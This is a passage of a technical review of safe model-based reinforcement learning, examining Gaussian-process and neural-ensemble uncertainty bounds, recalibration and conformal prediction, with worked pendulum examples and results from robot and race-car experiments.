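A Matérn kernel's smoothness $\nu$ must exceed the number of inputs. The pendulum has three inputs, so the Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ is not covered, because $\gamma^3$ grows like $N^{9/8}$, faster than $N$. The cart-pole has five inputs and needs $\nu>5$. This assumption is mild for the squared-exponential kernel, whose $\gamma$ grows polylogarithmically, but it excludes the Matérn kernels that engineers usually choose. Vignola and colleagues call the assumption mild and say only that Matérn kernels must be sufficiently smooth.

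A kernel that barely satisfies the condition is not much better. With $\nu=7/2$ and three inputs, $\gamma^3$ grows like $N^{0.9}$, so the bound on the number of episodes $N$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-20}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the bound by about a million.

### Counting the reward lost while learning

ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so the agent may collect no reward in every earlier episode. Wendl and colleagues instead bound the regret of SOOPER, the algorithm that switches to a safe prior policy when the next action might exceed the budget. Vignola and colleagues describe this bound as sublinear.

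The comparison is with the best of all safe policies, not only the reachable ones. This is possible because of a strong assumption about the prior policy, that its expected cost from every state is no higher than the best policy's. Leaving the motor off does not meet this assumption, because a pendulum that starts upright would fall and incur a cost of 0.65, while the best policy holds it up at no cost. A controller that brakes the fall might meet it.

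With such a controller as a backup, the agent can try a strong torque for a few steps and then let the backup end the attempt, so it never has to run the medium-torque policies from start to finish. But before the agent has learned to reach the upright position, the designer must supply a controller that is safe there and in any other states that only the best policy visits.

The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound $B$ and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and it requires the best policy to stay strictly below the budget. Rewards and costs are discounted, so later steps count for less. When a simulated episode ends because the backup would take over, the agent counts a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would still earn.

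With a discount factor of 0.95 and the pendulum numbers, the theoretical penalty for uncertainty is again very large, adding about 3,200 to the cost of a step for each unit of $\|\sigma_n\|$. Over a long episode, a constant uncertainty of 0.0000016 would use up the budget of 0.1. If uncertainty is similar everywhere, the backup therefore chooses every action until the agent has at least 8 billion measurements.

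Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on two sets of simulated control tasks, RWRL and SafetyGym, with prior policies trained on recorded data or in simulators. SOOPER was substantially safer and earned more reward than the other safe-exploration algorithms, and it also learned on real hardware. These experiments used neural networks, so they are evidence for the design but not for the regret theorem. The theorem's safety claim also has the gap described earlier, because the fallback rule lets an agent take the same small risk repeatedly.

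### Learning without resets

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* avoids the resets that all of these algorithms need between episodes. The agent, for example a drone, keeps replanning $T$ steps ahead. Each plan must satisfy the limits at every step, under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. It must also end in a known *safe set* of states, such as those close to hovering. The agent must be able to stay in this set indefinitely and to steer between any two of its states within a fixed number of steps.

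The agent looks for a plan that, under at least one plausible model, reaches a pair where the band is wide. The drone may not get there, because that model may be wrong, but it learns something either way. If it ends up close to the planned trajectory, it takes measurements where the band is wide. If it ends up far away, the model must have been wrong at some pair along the real trajectory, so the band was wide there too.

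For this argument to work, the plan has to aim for more uncertainty than the agent can count on measuring. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the width (from bottom to top of the band) that at least one measurement is sure to have. Then the plan has to reach a width of at least

$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1})\,(\varepsilon_c+\bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the largest possible disturbance, $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy, and $L_w$ that of the band's width. The agent stops when no safe plan reaches this width. The number of planning rounds is at most the largest $N$ with

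$$\frac{N}{\beta_N^2\,\gamma_N}\ \le\ \frac{8T}{\varepsilon_c^2\,\ln(1+T/\sigma^2)} .$$

(The paper writes $\beta$ for the square of the width factor.) The bound is of order $\gamma^2/\varepsilon_c^2$, which has one fewer factor of $\gamma$ than the bounds for ActSafe and SBSRL. For Matérn kernels it requires only $\nu>d_z/2$, so it covers $\nu=5/2$ with three inputs.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the formula for $\varepsilon_d$ obscures part of the difficulty. Suppose the pendulum's policy stabilises it, with $L=0.9$, and plans cover 20 steps. With $\beta=7$ and a standard deviation that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, $L_w$ is 14. Without disturbances, stopping at a width of 0.05 then requires $\varepsilon_c=0.0004$, and the bound is about 60 billion rounds. For $L=1.2$, the bound is about 30 trillion rounds and, as the paper points out, it grows exponentially with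 the horizon.

Disturbances are a bigger problem. If they can reach 0.1, $\varepsilon_d$ is at least 12 even for $L=0.9$. The band for the pendulum is only about 9 wide before the agent collects any data, so the agent would stop before its first round. The paper states that the achievable accuracy has a lower limit proportional to the size of the disturbances. For this pendulum, the limit is so high that the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

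Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the agent has only one task. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, computes two values before each round: the highest reward possible under any plausible model, and a reward that some safe plan is certain to achieve. It stops when the two are close enough, and otherwise explores, preferably near the most promising trajectory. It always keeps a safe way back but does not have to use it. The theorem guarantees that SageDynX stays safe, stops within the same number of rounds and ends with a nearly optimal reachable policy. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics accurately inside the safe set.

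SageDynX was tested on two tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a drone with a six-dimensional state had to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances. In the other, a car with a four-dimensional state had to follow a race track. The baselines were an agent that never learned and one that explored first and then pursued the task, much like ActSafe but without resets. The second baseline explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. In both tasks, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth of the baselines' regret, measured by the distance from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. Computing one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average.

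These results suggest that exploring near the task saves a lot of time. The worst-case bound does not reflect this saving because it is the same for both of the paper's algorithms. The implementation checked a finite number of sampled models, so it did not test the bound.

### How much the bounds could improve

The same paper also proves a lower bound: no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every function with norm at most $B$ unless it takes a certain number of measurements. Up to constants, this number is

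$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{d_z/2}\ \text{(squared-exponential)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{d_z/\nu}\ \text{(Matérn)} .$$

The proof uses a system whose next state depends only on the action, with the next state itself as the reward. Learning to control it means finding the highest point of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem for which Scarlett and colleagues had proved lower bounds in 2017. (The paper puts the number of state coordinates in the exponent, but what counts is the number of inputs the function depends on, written $d_z$ here.)

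The two factors arise because the function may be flat except for one bump of height about $\varepsilon$. Detecting the bump at a given place takes about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ measurements. Under a Matérn kernel, a function with norm $B$ can have a bump as narrow as $(\varepsilon/B)^{1/\nu}$, so there are about $(B/\varepsilon)^{d_z/\nu}$ places where it could be.

For three inputs, $\nu=5/2$, $B=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives about 335 measurements, or 17 episodes of 20 steps, ignoring the unknown constant. The upper bounds and the lower bound differ by many orders of magnitude and grow at very different rates. The table shows how many times more data each bound requires when the error tolerance is halved, again for three inputs.

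| Bound | Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | Matérn, $\nu=7/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe and SBSRL, order $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ | No bound | 1 million |
| Learning without resets, order $\gamma^2/\varepsilon_c^2$ | 256 | 32 |
| Lower bound | 9 | 7 |

For the squared-exponential kernel, each bound grows by a factor of four, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper concludes that its exploration strategy is close to optimal for that kernel. This holds for the dependence on $\varepsilon$, but the logarithm has exponent $2d_z$ in the upper bound and $d_z/2$ in the lower bound.

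The system used to prove the lower bound has no safety limit that makes learning harder, so 335 measurements is a minimum for learning in general. How many more a safe learner needs is an open question.

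## Neural-network ensembles in place of Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes are impractical for large data sets, because ten times as much data takes a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the computing time. The pendulum's 2,500 measurements are few enough, but the race car on which Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL had 25,000 before it began to learn online. As and colleagues trained robots with cameras for 5 million steps, and the kernel matrix alone for that much data would fill 200 terabytes. Approximations need less computation, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who use one based on random features in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, warn that it usually underestimates the uncertainty.

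Camera images are a problem for Gaussian processes even when data are scarce. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and a squared-exponential kernel compares two images pixel by pixel. If a robot seen from above moves by its own width, it shares no pixels with its old position, and the kernel gives the two images a similarity no higher than if the robot had crossed the room.

A single image also does not show how fast the robot is moving. To address this, As and colleagues use a recurrent network that compresses earlier images into a short vector and predicts the vector's next value. This vector replaces the state. Because the representation is learned during training, there is no fixed function $f^*$ for a plausible set to contain, so the definition of calibration does not directly apply.

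### Training an ensemble

A *probabilistic ensemble* consists of several networks, often five. Network $i$ takes a state-action pair $z$ and outputs a mean $m_i(z)$ and a variance $v_i(z)$ for each coordinate of the next state. In one coordinate, training minimises

$$\sum_t\left[\frac{(y_t-m_i(z_t))^2}{2\,v_i(z_t)}+\frac12\ln v_i(z_t)\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the observed outcome at $z_t$. A large variance makes the first term small and the second one large. The best compromise is a variance equal to the average squared error at that pair, so $v_i$ learns the noise. The networks start from different random weights and usually see the data in a different order.

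The average of the $M$ means replaces the posterior mean $\mu_n$, and their spread replaces $\sigma_n$:

$$\mu_n(z)=\frac1M\sum_i m_i(z),\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=\frac1M\sum_i\big(m_i(z)-\mu_n(z)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose five networks predict that a torque will change the pendulum's speed by 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.44, each with a variance of 0.01. The mean is 0.40, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.03, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. Some implementations leave out the variances and train each network on squared error alone. Curi and colleagues note that such deterministic ensembles do not represent the noise correctly.

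As and colleagues describe the ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior over models, but the approximation is loose. Suppose a torque $u$ changes the speed by $wu$, and the agent measures the change three times at a torque of 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each member fits only $w$, and training brings it to the average of the three measurements whatever value it starts from. All five members therefore agree exactly, whereas the posterior for $w$ under a broad prior would have a standard deviation of 0.06.

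For linear models, an ensemble can sample exactly from the posterior if each member is trained on its own copy of the data with fresh noise added, and a penalty pulls its weights towards a random draw from the prior. Ordinary ensembles use neither the added noise nor this penalty. Their members disagree because a large network can fit the same data in many ways, and the starting weights influence which fit training finds. The disagreement is therefore largest where the data least constrain such a network's predictions, which is often also where the data are sparse.

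### Five networks and the plausible set

An ensemble of five networks almost certainly does not include $f^*$. SBSRL's safety theorem holds with a finite set of models because a draw from the Gaussian-process prior has a known minimum probability of being close to $f^*$. Nobody has such a bound for trained networks. Vignola and colleagues write that a deep ensemble need not have a member close to $f^*$, and they call the network version of their algorithm an empirical heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

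The members can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose the pendulum has only swung gently, within half a radian of the bottom. Over that range gravity's pull is almost proportional to the angle, and many common networks extend a straight line beyond the data. At 3 radians, nearly upright, this line predicts that gravity changes the speed by 1.47 radians per second in one step, when the true value is 0.07. All five networks could make this mistake with only small differences in slope. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and $\lambda=\eta=1$ would have a standard deviation above 0.9 there, close to its value before any data.

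Ensembles also lack a derivation of the width factor. The proof for Gaussian processes uses the exact formula for $\sigma_n$, and there is no such formula for the spread of five networks. At inputs where all five make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is zero, so no finite multiple of it covers the error.

### Measured disagreement in a walking robot

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured how far off the disagreement is in a published model of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model is a five-member ensemble. Its designers subtract the disagreement from the reward so that a policy trained in simulation avoids situations where the model is unreliable. Singh compared the model's predictions with 20 recorded trajectories of 400 steps each.

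The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well. At a horizon of 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90. But it was far too small, since only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a Gaussian. If the errors were Gaussian and their standard deviation were a constant multiple of the disagreement, that multiple would be about 17.

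Much of the shortfall came from how the published code simulates trajectories. After each step, it averages the five predictions and starts every member's next prediction from that average, so differences between the members don't accumulate over the steps, while their errors do. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33 percent, which corresponds to errors about 2.3 times too large.

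The five members also share most of their network and differ only in their final layers. If the shared part maps two states to the same internal values, each member predicts the same outcome for both, so their disagreement cannot distinguish the states. Even for one-step predictions, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied. Some of that gap may come from noise in the recordings, which disagreement is not meant to cover.

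The code contains a separate fault in the predicted variances. Instead of the loss above, it draws a prediction from the member's Gaussian and minimises the squared error of that draw. On average, this error is

$$(y_t-m_i(z_t))^2+v_i(z_t),$$

which is smallest when $v_i$ is zero, however noisy the data. The variances accordingly collapsed. This did not affect the reward penalty, because the code never uses them there.

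Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the miscalibration would harm a learner. The designers never claimed to produce calibrated intervals, and if the disagreement is off by a constant factor, the penalty weight can compensate. A safety check tolerates less error, because an interval that is too narrow can make an unsafe policy look safe. Singh also tried multiplying the disagreement by a factor fitted separately for each horizon. This restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so a few errors were still much larger than the rescaled disagreement implied.

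### Recalibration

A more flexible correction has been available since 2018. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct a trained model's probabilities with data held back from training:

1. For each held-out transition, compute the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the observed one.
2. For each level $p$ between 0 and 1, compute the share of transitions with $p_t\le p$. In a calibrated model this share is $p$.
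3. Fit an increasing function $R$ that turns each level into the observed share.
4. From then on, replace every probability $p$ that the model outputs with $R(p)$.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes lie below the model's 95 percent mark, then $R(0.95)=0.80$, and the procedure relabels that mark as 80 percent. The new 95 percent mark lies further out.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on each of eight standard data sets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. The error is the sum of squared differences between stated and observed frequencies. Ensembles without recalibration had errors between 0.027 and 0.242, so an ensemble may be well calibrated on one data set and badly on another.

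In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) built this correction into the learning loop. After each round of data collection, the agent splits its data in two, trains the model on one part, fits $R$ on the other and plans with the corrected model. On Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, the method matched the best results of the time with half as much data.

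Malik and colleagues also prove that, in systems with finitely many states, a calibrated model predicts the value of a policy exactly. The theorem averages over the states that the policy visits in the long run, so the model has to be calibrated for that policy. A model that always predicts the long-run distribution of states, whatever the current state and action, meets the definition of calibration. It gives the correct value for the policy that produced the data, but it predicts the same states for every other policy, so a planner could not use it to choose between policies.

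### Why recalibration does not deliver the formal condition

Papers with theorems about calibrated models often mention recalibration as the way to include neural networks. For Bayesian neural networks, As and colleagues suggest the 2018 recalibration method. Ganguly and colleagues write in 2026 that the one-step predictions of networks can be recalibrated. Curi and colleagues go further and incorrectly state that recalibration makes networks satisfy the formal calibration condition.

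Two pendulums can behave identically except near 6 radians per second, where the agent has collected no data. With the same noise, they produce the same training and held-out data, so recalibration returns the same intervals for both. If their true dynamics near 6 radians per second differ by more than the width of the interval there, that interval must be wrong for at least one of them. A norm bound avoids the problem by limiting how much two such pendulums can differ. Kuleshov and colleagues make no such assumption, and they promise correct frequencies only for new data from the same source.

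Their recalibration uses one function $R$ for all state-action pairs, so the intervals can be too wide or too narrow even where there are data. Suppose the model's predicted standard deviation is correct at 90 percent of the pairs and five times too small at the other 10 percent. To reach 95 percent coverage overall, recalibration widens all intervals from ±1.96 to about ±3.4 predicted standard deviations. Coverage is then 99.9 percent at the pairs where the prediction was correct and only about 50 percent at the rest.

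Another difficulty is that held-out data contain noise, whereas the formal condition concerns the expected next state. Suppose all five networks predict the same speed, which is 0.03 radians per second too low everywhere. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, their 95 percent intervals cover 94 percent of the measured speeds, a shortfall few tests would flag. But the epistemic band has zero width and misses $f^*$ at every state-action pair. Over 20 steps, the errors can add up to 0.6 radians per second.

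Curi and colleagues are right under one reading. Their definition requires only that some sequence of width factors exists. If the errors are bounded and the ensemble's disagreement never gets arbitrarily close to zero, a large enough factor always exists, with or without recalibration. But planning requires the factor's value, and held-out frequencies do not provide it.

### Coverage under a new policy

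Conformal prediction, which takes its margin directly from held-out errors, has the same weakness when the policy changes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect using a fixed model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. Their data were 192 transitions recorded from a real arm that picked up, pushed and folded objects. They drew mostly small movements for calibration and mostly large ones for testing, which changed the frequencies of the transitions but not the transitions themselves or the model.

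| Distance between the two distributions | Coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The distance is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Coverage can fall by at most this amount, so in the last row the theory guarantees only 26 percent coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives a more general bound for calibration data from several sources, in which the loss can be twice as large, and recommends giving less weight to data from sources that differ a lot from the new one.

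Mittal and Gupta's reweighting weights each calibration transition by how much more often it occurs under the new distribution. In the last row, the largest movements get about 20 times their original weight. The correction works well here because the experimenters had samples from both distributions and the same transitions occurred in both. For a new policy, the weights also depend on which states it will reach, which the agent cannot know before running it. If the policy reaches states that never occur in the calibration data, reweighting cannot correct for them.

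Reweighted coverage is still an average over the new policy's transitions, so it may be right overall but too low in parts of the state space. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the margin locally. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage at pairs outside the calibration data. The bound depends on how densely the calibration pairs lie, and it requires the distribution of errors to change only gradually between nearby pairs. This is another smoothness assumption, this time on the model's errors, and the designer has to justify it before relying on the guarantee.

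### Adjusting the margin during operation

*Adaptive conformal prediction* corrects the margin while the agent acts. Zhou and colleagues use it in a safe learning algorithm. At step $k$, the margin is the one that past errors would have exceeded with frequency $a_k$. The algorithm then checks whether the new error exceeds the margin, sets $e_k=1$ if it does and 0 otherwise, and updates

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+h\,(a-e_k),$$

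where $a$ is the intended frequency of misses and $h$ a step size. With $a=0.02$ and $h=0.05$, a miss lowers $a_k$ by 0.049 and so widens the margin, while every hit raises it by 0.001. (The paper describes the effect on the margin the wrong way round.) It takes 49 hits to offset one miss.

Adding up the updates over $K$ steps gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e_k=a+\frac{a_1-a_{K+1}}{hK}.$$

If the margin becomes infinite whenever $a_k$ is negative, then $a_k$ never falls below $-h$. With $a_1=0.02$, this means at most 2.14 percent of the first 1,000 steps can be misses. This limit holds for any model and any policy, and it doesn't require exchangeable data or a norm bound.

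The guarantee does not restrict when the misses happen. After 500 hits in a row, $a_k$ has risen to 0.52, so about half of the past errors exceed the current margin. If the pendulum then enters an unfamiliar region, the next eleven predictions can all miss before the margin becomes infinite. A cautious explorer should expect long calm periods followed by something new. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless treat the 2 percent in their theorem as a probability that applies at each step. That would require exchangeable data, the assumption the adaptive method was supposed to make unnecessary.

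Their experiments are more encouraging than this suggests. They simulated a cart-pole and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) for 100 learning runs each, and counted a run as safe if it never left the permitted states during training.

| Algorithm | Safe runs, cart-pole | Safe runs, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| LC³, without a safety limit | 0% | 0% |
| Safety check without a margin | 19% | 0% |
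| Safety check with the adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The margin matters, but the systems were small, the noise was low, and the agent began with a rough physical model whose masses were wrong. The learned model is a regression on random features, so the results do not show how the method would work with an ensemble.

### ActSafe with camera images

Yarden As and colleagues tested the ensemble version of ActSafe on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without hitting obstacles. The robot sees only camera images. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and its total cost may be at most 25.

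To simulate a plan, the algorithm picks a random member of the ensemble at every step and takes the next state from that member. The planner adds a multiple of the members' disagreement $\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost of each step. The theoretical multiple would again be far too large to use, so As and colleagues tune it by hand.

The agent first collected 200,000 steps of warm-up data, during which violations did not count. Over ten random seeds, ActSafe then violated the limit much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO on all tasks. LAMBDA, which also plans with a Bayesian model of the images, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had a much higher safety cost. BSRP-Lag, another model-based method, generally did worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA on both reward and safety. CPO learns without a model.

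In a variant where the robot earns a reward only near its goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed an agent that pursued reward from the start. ActSafe exceeded the safety limit once, in the goal-reaching task. The Gaussian-process version had no violations on the pendulum and cart-pole, so ActSafe was somewhat less safe on the larger tasks.

Training lasted 5,000 episodes, far fewer than ActSafe's theorem would require even for a Gaussian process.

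The agent's safety also depends on the optimiser. As and colleagues replaced their optimiser, which puts a steep barrier in front of the cost limit, with a more common one that raises the penalty when violations occur. The agent then no longer stayed within the limit throughout learning, even though the ensemble, the warm-up data and the pessimism were unchanged.

### SBSRL on a race car

Vignola and colleagues tested the network version of SBSRL on a real remote-controlled car that takes a new command 60 times a second. The car had to drive to a target behind a row of tyres. The safety constraint set a budget of 15 for the kinetic energy lost in collisions during an episode, which allowed light contact.

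The car has a seven-dimensional state and a two-dimensional action. Commands and measurements arrive with a delay, so the latest measurement is not enough to predict what the car will do. The model therefore takes a window of past measurements and commands, 45 inputs in total. For a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, SBSRL's theorem would require a smoothness $\nu$ above 45.

SBSRL used five networks and limited the cost predicted under each one separately. A comparison version limited only the average predicted cost. Both started from the same model, trained on 25,000 transitions. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost budget, while the comparison version incurred higher costs.

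The experiment had three random seeds. Even if all three runs were safe in every episode, this would only rule out, at the 95 percent level, that more than 63 percent of runs are unsafe. In simulation, Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL 25 times on each of five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and report that it stayed safe in all episodes. A standard model-based method without pessimism broke the limit on some of the tasks. If the 25 runs on each task were independent, they would rule out, at the same level, that more than 11 percent of runs on that task are unsafe. They are not quite independent, because each starting model was used for five runs.

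Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks on the cart-pole. Five were enough to keep the agent safe, and adding more kept it further from the limit but slightly reduced its reward. This suggests that the most pessimistic of five networks was pessimistic enough for that task, but it does not show that any of them was close to $f^*$.

### What the warm-up data replace

Both papers acknowledge that a network with random weights cannot keep an agent safe. In the theory, the agent starts with a kernel, a norm bound $B$ and a safe seed. The warm-up data replace all three. They make the model accurate in the situations they cover and provide a first policy that the agent can improve.

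How the agent gets the data greatly affects safety. The race car's 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, came from a policy that was safe but slow to earn reward, so the experiment was meant to be safe from the beginning. ActSafe's 200,000 steps correspond to 200 episodes without a safety limit. This phase makes up only 4 percent of all steps, and As and colleagues compare it to supervised training in a controlled setting. Without such a setting, the collisions in this phase would have to be counted too.

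Data cannot fully replace a norm bound, because $B$ restricts the dynamics everywhere, including where the agent has never been. If the first policy never takes a corner fast, the data contain no information about when the tyres start to slip. The networks still make predictions for fast corners, but the accuracy of those predictions depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate.

As and colleagues tested a mild case of this. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then moved to another with a different motor gear and floor friction. With pessimism and the barrier optimiser, it adapted safely in the five runs. Without them, the transfer was not always safe. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward, and they note that how much pessimism an agent needs depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system.
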